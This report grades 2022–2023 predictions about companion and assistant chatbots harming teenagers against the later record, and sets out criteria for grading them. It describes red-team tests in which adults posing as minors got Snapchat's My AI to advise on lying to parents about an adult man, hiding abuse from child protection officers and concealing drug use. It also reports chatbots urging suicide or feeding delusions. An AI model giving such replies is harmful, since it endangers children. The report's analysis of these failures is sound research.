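# How well early predictions about chatbot harms to young users held up

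## Chatbots and their young users in early 2023

Chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language, date from the 1960s. Between the autumn of 2022 and the spring of 2023, several companies released far more fluent ones, and teenagers could use most of them on a phone for free. Young users, meaning people under 18, could ask them about homework or films. They could also tell them about feelings, relationships or personal troubles to get comfort or advice (confidant use). Within months, researchers, campaigners, journalists, officials and the companies themselves were predicting where confidant use would lead.

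### How a program comes to sound caring

The new chatbots ran on large language models. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by Britain's data protection regulator on one such product, defines a large language model broadly, as a set of algorithmic systems that can recognise, summarise, translate, predict and generate content using very large datasets. Conversation relies mainly on prediction. The model has learned from an enormous quantity of text which words tend to follow others, and it composes a reply one word at a time, based on what the user wrote and the words already chosen. Designers aim for text that sounds like something a human would say, as Stover explains in *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023), though that text may be false.

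A chatbot can sound sympathetic just by predicting likely text. People console each other in a great deal of written text, so a consoling reply is a likely continuation of a message about a horrible day. Developers can then strengthen this tendency. *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (Xie and Pentina, 2022) describes how this worked in Replika, an app advertised as "a friend who always listens". Its developers took GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on conversations that users had shared. Users could vote each reply up or down, and the app favoured the replies with the best record of upvotes.

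### The products within a teenager's reach

Companies sell companion chatbots as a friend, partner or character to talk to, and general-purpose assistants as help with many tasks, from drafting a letter to explaining a sum. Both can run on the same kind of model, and people don't always use them as marketed. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of how people relate to the two kinds of product, found that some people used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

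Replika was the oldest of the chatbots discussed here. Pollina and Coulter (2023), in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, date its launch to 2017, though Xie and Pentina give November 2018. Its owner, the San Francisco company Luka, offered it free and earned around $2 million a month from extras such as voice chats. According to GALA's *The Italian Data Protection Authority Blocks AI Chatbot Replika* (2023), a note from an alliance of advertising lawyers, the terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, but the sign-up form asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. When the Italian authority's testers told the chatbot they were minors, the conversation continued. The authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data on 2 February 2023. According to *AI*, a later notice from the European Data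 Protection Board summarising the final Italian decision of April 2025, Luka had no age verification until the day of the February 2023 order, although it had declared that minors were excluded.

Character.AI opened a public test version on 16 September 2022, which let anyone create characters for other users to talk to. According to the Welsh government's education site Hwb, the characters can be real people, fictional figures or the user's own inventions, and they stay in role, which makes the conversation feel genuine. A later version of the company's terms, reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, sets a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. A parent who is suing the company told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that Apple's store rated the app for ages 12 and over in 2023.

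Chai was another phone app with chatbot characters. Its makers did not design it for therapy, but Stover reports, citing the company's website, that people used it to talk about loneliness, eating disorders and insomnia.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, came out on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. By the end of March 2023, OpenAI's terms set the minimum age at 13, but the company had no mechanism to verify users' ages. Nobody marketed ChatGPT to teenagers as a friend, but it matters to the forecasts because so many people used it and because other companies could build on OpenAI's technology.

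Snap, the owner of the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI on 27 February 2023 for subscribers to its paid tier, which cost $3.99 a month in the United States. It opened the chatbot to all users from 19 April. Unlike Replika, Snap did not have to attract teenagers, because many already used its app. In a letter to five technology executives, the US senator Michael Bennet (2023) cited a Pew Research Center survey which found that almost 60 percent of American teenagers used Snapchat. Fortune (2023) reported that My AI was pinned above conversations with friends at the top of the chat tab. Waite (2023), in *Snapchat's new 'virtual friend' is a Black Mirror episode waiting to happen*, noted that only paying subscribers could unpin it.

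My AI does not fit neatly into either product type. Snap advertised it for gift ideas, hiking plans and recipes, and its launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), told users not to share secrets with it or rely on it for advice. But the chatbot's design encouraged users to treat it as a confidant. Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a later review by the children's media charity, found that the chatbot introduced itself as a virtual friend, had a profile like any other user's, and was always available, encouraging and quick to agree.

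The ICO's decision also describes how the chatbot worked, as Snap explained it later in 2023. Snap sent OpenAI each message along with earlier messages, a marker showing whether the user's profile gave an age between 13 and 17, the user's city if the user had shared a location, and Snap's written rules for replies. OpenAI's model used this information to generate an answer. Snap then checked the answer against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found a match. Certain queries also brought up vetted information and self-help resources. Each of these steps is a safeguard, which means any measure meant to stop harmful replies or harmful use, including refusals, age checks, crisis referrals and parental controls.

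Snap did not announce the age marker until about six weeks after launch, in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*, after adults posing as teenagers had published some alarming replies from the chatbot. From then on, the chatbot was supposed to take a user's birthdate into account even if the user never mentioned an age. The birthdate was whatever the user had typed on joining, so a child who had lied about it got the adult version, as Waite pointed out. Snap told the ICO that it also inferred users' ages and used the lower of the two ages.

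The same decision contains rare early UK figures on who used a new chatbot. From 1 March to 18 April 2023, when only subscribers had access, about 35.5 percent of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17. That age group made up about 25.5 percent of daily active subscribers in March, so teenagers with access seem to have been more likely to use the chatbot than adults with access. After the general release, teenagers made up about 13 percent of April's monthly users, close to their share of Snapchat's UK audience. These figures don't show what users talked about, but Snap itself listed movies, sports, games, pets and math as common topics.

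### Why people confide in machines

People had confided in much cruder programs. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations without a language model. ELIZA scanned a sentence for keywords, took the one with the highest rank, and applied a rule attached to it. For example, a rule could split "It seems that you hate me" around "you" and "me", drop the opening, and add a stock phrase to the rest to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

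Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they continued to feel heard and understood, and they went on to credit the program with knowledge and insight it did not have. Weizenbaum described all this as "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

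Weizenbaum expected people to lose their fascination with ELIZA once they saw how simple the program was. That prediction held up poorly. Stover repeats the story that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could be alone with ELIZA. More than half a century later, many of the Replika users whom Xie and Pentina interviewed knew that the chatbot was software but still felt responsible for its emotional wellbeing, and would comfort it when it apologised for a mistake.

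The researchers interviewed only 14 Replika users, aged 18 to 60 and mostly men. They found 12 of them by messaging 42 people who had recently posted more than once in a Replika forum on Reddit, a method likely to favor enthusiasts. Most interviewees said they had downloaded the app because they were lonely and needed someone to talk to, often during the pandemic. Nine reported some degree of attachment, and four of those called themselves deeply connected or even addicted.

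Xie and Pentina explained the pattern with attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to describe the bond between children and parents. A frightened child seeks out and stays close to a caregiver, who serves as a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore. The interviewees used Replika in a similar way. They kept it open beside them at work and turned to it when anxious, and a few said it had helped them be more open with their real friends. But one man lost interest in his chatbot and became rude to it when social distancing rules relaxed and he could see people again.

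Xie and Pentina thought that such chatbots could have therapeutic uses, but they also reported one user with signs of addiction, whose hours with the chatbot had harmed his real life. They worried that teenagers might shift their attachments from friends to software. In a complaint relevant to safeguards, users said they disliked obviously scripted answers, such as the self-help material that appeared when they typed "anxiety" or "depression".

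The study had no data on minors. Xie and Pentina called teenagers and young adults the dominant users of Replika and asked for research on them, but the only age figure they gave was that 53 percent of users were under 30, which doesn't show how many were teenagers. Other research was also sparse, and its findings conflicted. They cite one team that tracked users of an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and concluded that people cannot make friends with such a program, and another researcher who interviewed 18 Replika users and concluded that they can. *Too human and not human enough* (2022), an analysis of Replika users' own accounts, noted that earlier work had found largely positive outcomes, and argued that the features that produce the benefits can also produce harm. In September 2023, Stover still found few people in health care or technology asking whether chatbots might damage mental health.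 Anyone who made a prediction about 14-year-olds in early 2023 was extrapolating from adults, social media or a handful of test conversations.

### Teenage distress before the new chatbots

Forecasters had much better data on how teenagers themselves were doing. Every two years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US health agency, surveys a nationally representative sample of high school students, who answer nearly 100 questions during a class period (Psychiatric News, 2023). The autumn 2021 survey was the first since the pandemic began. In it, 42 percent of students reported persistent sadness or hopelessness during the past year, and 29 percent reported poor mental health, according to the CDC's *2021 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results*.

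The figures for girls were the most widely repeated. The CDC's *U.S. Teen Girls Experiencing Increased Sadness and Violence* (2023), released on 13 February, two weeks before My AI, reported that 57 percent of girls had felt persistently sad or hopeless, compared with 29 percent of boys, and that 30 percent of girls had seriously considered suicide. Roll Call's *CDC* (2023) gives the shares who felt sad or hopeless ten years earlier as 36 percent of girls and 21 percent of boys, though the chart in the CDC's release shows 35 percent for girls.

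Five weeks later Bennet built his letter on these numbers. He argued that it was easy to see the risk of exposing young people in such a state to chatbots that had at times been abusive or had suggested self-harm. The same numbers could also support the opposite argument, that millions of unhappy teenagers might benefit from a listener available at any hour. The survey doesn't show which argument is right, but it does provide a baseline. The students answered a year before ChatGPT existed, so the new chatbots cannot have caused their distress, and the trend was already rising. The high base rate of distress also means that any product popular with teenagers will have many distressed users, some of whom will come to harm whatever the product does.

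### The question and the four grades

This report compares predictions from late 2022 and 2023 with the record to December 2026. Once a prediction is precise enough to check, it receives one of four grades. It is "borne out" if events matched it in substance, and "partly borne out" if they matched only some of it or matched it more weakly than the forecaster said. It is "not borne out" if the evidence is good enough to show the predicted outcome but does not show it. It "cannot yet be judged" if the evidence is missing or too weak to support a verdict either way.

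## What was predicted, and by whom

The grades will be fair only if the predictions are a representative sample of what people expected at the time. Old predictions are usually found after something terrible happens, when journalists look for someone who saw it coming. This heavily favors warnings that came true and leaves out those that came to nothing. For example, *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) followed a series of press reports about people who had become delusional while using chatbots. It profiled Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who had warned of the danger two years earlier and now appeared to be right. Other readers seem to have found his warning the same way. His original article went from roughly 100 views a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news coverage grew.

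### Collecting forecasts without hindsight

Looking only for people who predicted the harms that occurred can make lucky guesses look like foresight. Suppose that 50 commentators in 2023 each warned of a different harm, and that each harm had a one in ten chance of occurring by 2026. About five of the harms would occur, and a search for people who predicted them would find five commentators with perfect records. A list of all 50 warnings, written down in 2023, would show that about 45 failed and would give no reason to think that those five commentators knew more than the rest.

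People who dismiss warnings can make the same mistake in reverse. In early March 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, published *The long shadow of GPT*, an essay about their dangers. One reader commented that it was stirring up a moral panic, and that religious zealots had once worried about the printing press too. The printing press is an easy example to choose now that those fears look silly, but warnings about cigarettes would have supported the opposite conclusion because they proved correct.

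The rules for collecting forecasts should be set before anyone checks which came true. This report covers forecasts made between August 2022, the month before Character.AI opened to the public, and December 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for just over a year. Each entry needs an author, a date, the reasons given and, where they survive, the exact words. It should also note whether the forecast was about minors, adults or everyone, and whether it came with a deadline, a number or a probability. The collection includes hopeful forecasts, forecasts that nothing much would happen, and forecasts that failed.

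Some predictions are hard to date. Marcus says he wrote one of his in August 2022, but it was published in December, and outsiders can check only the later date. Other forecasts survive only as phrases that a reporter chose for a news story. Any collection from this period will also contain too many strong opinions, whatever rule is used to select them, because people who expect little from a new product seldom write an article to say so.

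### Marcus on deaths

Marcus made the most specific of the warnings. In *The Dark Risk of Large Language Models*, published on 29 December 2022 as part of WIRED's predictions for the coming year, he predicted that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot, though he did not limit this to young people. He expected the chatbot's role in such a death to be hard to establish. He also described a case in which GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind hundreds of other companies' products, had urged suicide in a researcher's test.

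Marcus returned to the subject in April 2023, after the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide following weeks of conversation with a chatbot. He now expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". He argued that companies were releasing chatbots very quickly and that almost no rules governed their use. He predicted that language models would give a lot of incompetent advice because they were unreliable and did not understand human psychology. He thought much of the public would take that advice seriously, partly because media coverage had made chatbots sound cleverer and friendlier than they were.

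Marcus also addressed the objection that people had died by suicide after reading books or visiting internet chatrooms. He replied that every life matters, that chatbots operate on a far larger scale, and that people become intimate with them. One reader shared his worries but wanted a theory of how chatbots influence people before calling them a new kind of menace. The reader asked what the chatbot had done that Goethe had not, since Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides, and added that audiences cannot help responding to *King Lear* either.

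Intimacy could be the start of such a theory, since a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to the person using it. But Marcus did not develop the point, and he showed no calculation behind "hundreds or thousands". An estimate would have needed at least the number of vulnerable users and a rough idea of how often a conversation is the deciding factor. He had neither, so the figure is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. He qualified it with "perhaps" and gave no deadline.

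He wrote only briefly about minors, saying that children could be quite vulnerable and that there was an argument for keeping unaccompanied minors away from chatbots until the chatbots became more reliable. He expected misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs to matter more to society than bad advice. A month earlier, when asked whether language models would do more good than harm overall, he had answered that nobody yet knew.

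### The tests of My AI

The best-known evidence about young users came from two adults who posed as teenagers in March 2023. Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, signed up to Snapchat's My AI as a 13-year-old girl. Harris (2023), a fellow campaigner, posted the results on Twitter on 10 March, eleven days after the chatbot's launch. My AI suggested ways for the girl to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. According to the magazine Dazed, it replied "That's great news!" when she told it about the relationship. When she mentioned having sex for the first time, it recommended safe sex but gave tips on setting the mood. In another exchange, it explained how to cover a bruise before a visit from child protection officers, and how to change the subject if they asked about a secret her father had told her to keep.

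Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post published a similar test on 14 March. Posing as a 15-year-old boy, he told My AI that his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, and it suggested moving the app to a device they did not know about. It also advised him on hiding the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. The Irish Times columnist Breda O'Brien repeated the detail about hiding smells two months later in *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot*. Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet* described Fowler's article as a test of the safeguards Snap had advertised, and said My AI "quickly ran right through" them.

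The two tests showed that a chatbot with safeguards, inside an app used by many teenagers, could produce these replies within days of its release. They did not measure how often a real teenager would receive them. The testers were adults who chose subjects likely to cause trouble, and the public saw only the conversations they decided to publish.

Harris then predicted that even if Snap and OpenAI fixed the failures he had posted, they could not screen "the infinite range of unpredictable conversations" that a 13-year-old might have. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) gave a technical reason: a language model runs on probabilities more than rules, so its developers cannot fully predict the output. Some users break the limits deliberately, and others do so by accident. Harris also expected competition to make matters worse through what he called a "Race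 to Recklessness", in which every platform would have to add a chatbot or lose users to a rival that had one.

When My AI opened to all users in April, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a Los Angeles audience that the company was still "working to establish guardrails", Fortune reported. Snap had made much the same prediction as its critics. In its launch announcement, which O'Brien quoted with some scorn, the company warned that My AI "can be tricked into saying just about anything" and apologised in advance. Snap and Harris therefore agreed that bad replies would get through, but disagreed about whether that was a reason to keep the product away from children.

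Senator Bennet cited both tests in his letter of 21 March 2023 to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. He also argued that young people are more impressionable and impulsive than adults, and less able to tell fact from fiction, so the same reply is more dangerous to them. He asked the companies to answer a list of questions by 28 April, including whether they had assessed the risks to younger users before release and how many staff worked on the problem. The whole letter is about the risk to minors, but Bennet didn't predict how many would be harmed.

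### Dependence, low mood and delusions

An early warning came from safety experts at Google, which was itself building chatbots. In December 2022, they presented slides to executives about people who take life advice from AI. The New York Times reported on the slides the following August. According to NDTV's *Google Is Developing An AI Assistant That Offers Life Advice* (2023), which summarised the Times story, the experts thought such users could experience "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency". Firstpost adds that they expected some users to become so dependent that they might believe the program was sentient. The experts had no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of their employer's technology, which makes their warning more credible than a campaigner's. But only a few phrases of it are public, and none refers specifically to minors.

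O'Brien was much blunter about teenagers. She wrote in May 2023 that "vulnerable, lonely kids will become obsessed" with My AI and chatbots like it, because many teenagers were fragile after the pandemic and an endlessly supportive chatbot would spare them the awkward parts of real friendship. She thought most teenagers would use My AI as a slightly better Google or have it pretend to be a pop star, and only a minority would become addicted. Her column is unusually useful because she predicted both a common outcome and a rarer one, and she could be wrong about either without being wrong about the other.

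Ten days later, on 23 May, Nature published a letter by David Greenfield of the Center for Internet and Technology Addiction and Shivan Bhavnani of the Global Institute of Mental and Brain Health Investment. Stover quotes its main passages. In Greenfield and Bhavnani's account, a chatbot learns a user's interests and moods, and a social media company uses that knowledge to personalise what the user sees. The more personal the content, the harder it is to put down. Users then lose time for sleep, exercise and other people, which leads to anxiety, depression and sleep disorders. The letter gives the hypothetical example of a video in which avatars of a user's friends and family recommend an unhealthy diet.

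Researchers could measure each link in that chain, which makes the forecast easier to test than most of the warnings. However, Greenfield and Bhavnani were writing about social media with AI built into it, and about "susceptible individuals" of any age, so their forecast applies only by extension to young people who use chatbots as confidants. They also expected some benefits for learning.

In November 2023, Sternlicht interviewed Kara Kushnir, a child psychotherapist in New Jersey, about Meta's new chatbots, which had the faces of celebrities such as Kendall Jenner and Tom Brady (*Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction*, 2023). Kushnir argued that a child who confides in a chatbot may miss the chance to confide in a person, who might have known the child for years and could find the right help. She worried most about children with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity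 disorder. Some of her autistic patients believed they were making a real friend. She said this raised their self-esteem but might harm them in the end because the friendship was not real.

Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who had founded a company selling an AI reading coach, told Sternlicht that she had asked her nine-year-old daughter why the character with Jenner's face was named Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was famous and did not want people to recognize her. It had not occurred to the girl that she was looking at a chatbot. Meta responded that it was adding visible labels to its AI products and an alert to parents the first time their teenager talked to one of the characters, and that it consulted closely with experts in mental health and youth privacy.

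Other warnings were broader. Ettman and Galea (2023), writing about population mental health, thought AI might further break down the social ties that protect people. In September 2023 Stover collected similar fears, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's remark that humanity could "die through insanity" if technology made people unable to understand one another. She also suggested that children might be less likely than adults to notice an unsafe answer. That suggestion could easily be tested by comparing the two groups, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against Lanier's forecast.

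In August 2023, Østergaard warned in Schizophrenia Bulletin about a much smaller group, people already prone to psychosis. He argued that a chatbot seems alive even though its user knows it is a machine, and that the strain of holding both ideas could trigger delusions in these people. According to Dolan, he thought the risk was greater when the chatbot went along with far-fetched beliefs. There were no verified cases, so he made up examples, such as a person who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, or one who believes they have devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. He urged clinicians to learn how chatbots worked so that they would recognise such symptoms.

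In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he later said his prediction was based on a "gut feeling" he had after trying the chatbots himself. Still, he named a mechanism and said who was at risk before anyone had documented a case. He did not estimate how many people would be affected, and his prediction was not about minors specifically.

### Friends for everyone

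Many of the hopeful forecasts came from people who stood to profit from them. The boldest was on the website of the chatbot app Chai: "in two years' time 50 percent of people will have an AI best friend". The page was undated, but Stover quoted it on 11 September 2023, so the two years ran out in September 2025 at the latest. Because Chai named a share, a deadline and a fairly demanding kind of relationship, its forecast is easier to prove wrong than nearly any other here.

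Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, was vaguer. In July 2023 she predicted that the stigma of dating a chatbot would fade (Kahn, 2023). In an undated copy of a New York Magazine profile, she said she expected everyone to have an AI friend "someday soon". She gave her reasons in a Fox News interview, also undated, saying that users had opened up to Replika about their feelings and that it had helped them through grief, low self-esteem and post-traumatic stress. She was describing her own customers, and her account leaves out what happened to people who tried the app and gave up on it.

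The founders of Character.AI talked about loneliness too. Daniel De Freitas told Fortune (2023) that he wanted to give every person a "deeply personalized" superintelligence to help them live their best lives, which is more an ambition than a forecast. In No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer* (2023), an April podcast episode, his co-founder Shazeer said that many users were "lonely or troubled and need someone to talk to", and that some treated a video game character as their therapist. He called the emotional uses "just terrific". People who sent a message on a given day spent about two hours on the site, which he took as a sign that they were getting something of value. Asked what he expected users to do in future, he said the company would let them decide.

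Shazeer explained his reasoning more fully in September in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview on the website of one of his investors. He said an AI doctor would take a long time to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, "but friends you can do really fast". He described an AI friend as entertainment, where making things up was "a feature". He compared the proper standard to the one people apply to a comic book, and wanted to push ahead immediately, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

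Marcus, a pessimist, and Shazeer, an optimist, agreed that chatbots make things up and that lonely people would flock to them, but they disagreed about whether this would cause harm. Marcus thought it would, because lonely people would act on what they heard. Shazeer thought the fabrication hardly mattered, because people do not expect the truth from a fictional friend. But he had already said in April that users were bringing real troubles to these characters and calling one of them a therapist. Those users were not treating the characters as just fiction, so his description of them fits Marcus's argument better than his own.

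In June 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) predicted that AI companions "will soon become commonplace" and that the existing ones would look like toys in two or three years (a16z, 2023). Its partners reasoned that chatbots were always available and interested, that people already conducted friendships largely by text, and that many American adults were single. They admitted that most existing AI characters were not equipped to deal with mental health conditions, though one trained on millions of hours of therapy sessions might be. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users were so upset that the moderators of its Reddit forum pinned the details of a suicide hotline, which a16z cited as a sign of how passionate the users were.

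Only one of these hopeful forecasts was specifically about children. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, wrote in June 2023 that every child would have an AI tutor that was "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful" (quoted in Prakash, 2023). Equity Mates, an investing site, summarised a similar promise for adults, whose AI assistant would also serve as a coach, adviser and therapist. The forecast for children is about schooling. The word "compassionate" suggests something close to a confidant, but Andreessen did not say that children would tell the tutor their troubles or feel better for doing so.

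### What psychologists and clinicians hoped for

The most careful of the hopeful forecasts came from James Pennebaker, a psychologist at the University of Texas known for his research on expressive writing. In *GPT as a friend*, published on 19 June 2023, he thought that a workable AI friend might be possible "within the next few years" and that many users, perhaps most, would come to see it as a friend. He did not discuss teenagers, but he thought isolated people had the most to gain, especially those who were elderly, ill or disabled, because research had linked isolation to poor physical and mental health.

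Pennebaker doubted that a chatbot friend would damage other friendships, arguing that people don't usually lose old friends when they make a new one. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a chatbot is available all night, unlike a human friend who has to sleep and has other people to see. That is why Greenfield and Bhavnani worried about lost time. Pennebaker thought users could become obsessed, but not in the way they do with social media, because a private conversation has no "likes" to chase. His optimism depended on developers testing the technology exhaustively and building in rules for users who mentioned suicide, and he thought the versions available in 2023 were "not close to acceptable".

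According to Stover, clinicians mostly saw AI as good for mental health. Stover listed the usual reasons: a chatbot costs less than a therapist, works at any hour, and can serve an almost unlimited number of people, some of whom feel more comfortable talking to it than to a doctor. But many of the benefits clinicians had in mind involved a professional. Blease and Torous (2023), writing in BMJ Mental Health, discussed using AI to help with clinical notes and suggest possible diagnoses, and also warned of harms. Tom Insel, a psychiatrist who ran the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, told Marcus by email that AI could transform mental health care, "but not via a chatbot".

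These forecasts are easy to misuse because no expert quoted here predicted that the companion chatbots on sale in 2023 would make teenagers happier. If AI turned out to help psychiatrists write better notes, Insel would have been right, but that would not show how confiding in Character.AI affects a 14-year-old. Pennebaker's forecast was about an AI friend that did not exist yet.

### Expecting nothing much

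A few people expected trouble on a small scale or thought that others were overreacting. Andreessen, who invested in many AI companies, wrote an essay comparing the fear of AI in general to a "moral panic" (Fortune, 2023).

Jessica Melugin, who directed a technology centre at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a milder prediction that was more directly about young users. In the spring of 2023 she told Fox Business, in *Tech experts warn Snapchat's 'My AI' major 'misstep' has 'dangers ahead'*, that companies would make mistakes with chatbots and correct them, and that this was better than having Washington step in. She said parents should talk to their children about My AI much as they already did about vegetables and television. She had no doubt that children would use it: "If they're on Snapchat, they're going to use this." Unlike Harris, who expected failures to outpace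 any repairs, she expected the repairs to be good enough.

### Who, by when and how many

The table lists the main forecasts by date, with the people each one concerned and whatever its author committed to.

| Forecaster | Date | People concerned | Deadline | Number or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's safety staff | December 2022 | Anyone taking life advice from AI | None | None |
| Marcus, in WIRED | December 2022 | Everyone | End of 2023 | A first death |
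| Harris | March 2023 | Children | None | None |
| Bennet | March 2023 | Children and teenagers | None | None |
| Marcus | April 2023 | Everyone | None | "Perhaps" hundreds or thousands |
| O’Brien | May 2023 | Teenagers | None | A minority addicted |
| Greenfield and Bhavnani | May 2023 | Susceptible social media users | None | None |
| Andreessen | June 2023 | Children | None | Every child |
| Pennebaker | June 2023 | Everyone, above all the isolated | "Next few years" | Many users, perhaps most |
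| a16z | June 2023 | Everyone | "Soon" | None |
| Østergaard | August 2023 | People prone to psychosis | None | None |
| Chai | By September 2023 | Everyone | Two years | 50 percent |
| Kushnir | November 2023 | Children | None | None |

Only two of these forecasts, Marcus's first and Chai's, have a firm deadline, and both are about people of all ages. None of the forecasts about children has one. Harris, Bennet, Kushnir and Andreessen set no firm deadline, so their forecasts could still come true however much time passes.

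None of these commentators put a probability on harm to minors. The only probability any of them gave was for a different risk. Joseph Raczynski, a technology consultant whom Fox Business interviewed alongside Melugin, put the chance that AI would go off on its own and become sentient at 10 to 20 percent. Users of forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold attach probabilities to precise questions, and Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed a large group of experts about digital life in 2023. The table does not cover those sources, so someone there may have estimated the risk to teenagers.

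## How to turn a warning into a claim that can be graded

Few of the people who warned about chatbots in 2023 wrote as though anyone would check their predictions three years later. People who grade old forecasts often run into this problem. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many forecasts made ten or more years ahead were too imprecise to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, anyone with the right statistics can check a 1987 forecast that 52.0 percent of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990.

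Most warnings about chatbots are more like the data store example than the employment figure, so making them checkable takes several steps. A careless grader can bias the result for or against the forecaster at each step.

### From warning to claim

The grader first separates what a forecaster expected from what the forecaster wanted done, and grades only the expectation. Marcus's expectation that chatbots would give incompetent guidance is a prediction, but the case he saw for keeping unaccompanied minors away from them is advice. That advice could be sound even if no child ever came to harm, just as it makes sense to wear a seat belt on a journey that ends safely.

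To be graded, a prediction needs a population, an event, a date and a source for checking whether it came true. The population matters because a forecast about people of all ages can come true without affecting any teenagers. If the forecaster gave no deadline, the grader has to supply one. For the chatbot forecasts, that deadline is December 2026, so "not borne out" means only that the predicted event had not happened by then.

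Choosing a source to grade a claim against can be hard, even when the claim seems precise. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Muehlhauser reports that the graders had to guess whether it was right, because neither of their two sources had figures for exactly that year. Registers of AI incidents have a different problem, which is that their entries can be unreliable. *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice*, an entry in a register run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is labelled as AI-written. It attributes the chatbot to GPT-J in one paragraph and to ChatGPT in the next, and describes the death first as a direct result of the conversations and then as an indirect one. Someone who simply counted such entries would be treating a disputed cause as settled.

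Even with those details, people can read the same forecast differently. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts rated 100 forecasts from a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The experts agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. On average they judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate, but that average doesn't show where they disagreed.

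Writing down a strict and a lenient reading of each claim makes such disagreements explicit and gives a rule for grading. A claim that passes the strict reading is borne out, and one that passes only the lenient reading is partly borne out. If good evidence shows that it fails both, it is not borne out. If the evidence is too weak to apply either reading, the claim cannot yet be judged.

Ideally the grader does all this before looking at the outcomes. In December 2026 that is no longer quite possible, because anyone who follows the news has heard about the lawsuits. The next best thing is to take thresholds from the forecasters' own words, or from what people knew in 2023, and to exclude any evidence the forecasters already had. For example, the tests of Snapchat's My AI in March 2023 led Harris to predict further failures, so they can't also count as proof that he was right.

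### Criteria for the seven claims

The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 reduce to seven claims. The table sets out how to settle each one.

| Claim | People and deadline | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use claim:** large numbers of teenagers would confide in chatbots | Ages 13 to 17; December 2026 | At least one in ten do so | At least one in twenty do so | Nationally representative surveys that ask about confidant use |
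| **Content claim:** chatbots would give minors dangerous or sexual replies despite safeguards | Under 18; December 2026 | Several major products still do so after their makers announce fixes, and real minors receive the replies | Testers posing as minors get such replies from a major product after 2023 | Independent tests with published methods; authenticated chat records |
| **First-death claim:** the first death publicly tied to a chatbot would come in 2023 | Everyone; end of 2023 | Someone with direct knowledge publicly ties a 2023 death to a chatbot that year, and no earlier case exists | The first such report appears in 2023, whenever the person died | Established news outlets; official records |
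| **Scale claim:** more such incidents would follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Everyone; December 2026 | At least 200 further deaths meet the same standard | At least two further deaths meet it | Case lists checked against news reports and court filings |
| **Wellbeing claim:** confiding in chatbots would foster dependence and worsen young people's mental health | Under 18; December 2026 | Confidant use increases both dependence and distress | It increases one of them | Trials, or studies that follow the same young people and allow for earlier distress |
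| **Benefit claim:** chatbots would relieve loneliness or distress, including among the young | Everyone, with under-18s counted separately; December 2026 | Chatbots on general release bring lasting relief to under-18s as well as adults | They bring brief relief, or help only adults | Trials with a comparison group |
| **Response claim:** rules would lag behind deployment and lawsuits would come after the harm | United States, European Union and United Kingdom; December 2026 | No rules written for chatbots and minors are in force before the first death of a minor publicly tied to a chatbot, and lawsuits follow the harm | Such rules take effect only after chatbots are on general release | Laws, regulators' orders and court records |

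Some of these thresholds are matters of judgement. "Hundreds" can hardly mean fewer than 200, but "large numbers of teenagers" has no clear minimum. One in ten, or three students in a class of 30, seems large for something as private as confiding one's troubles. A reader who prefers one in four can apply that threshold to the same surveys and may reach a different grade.

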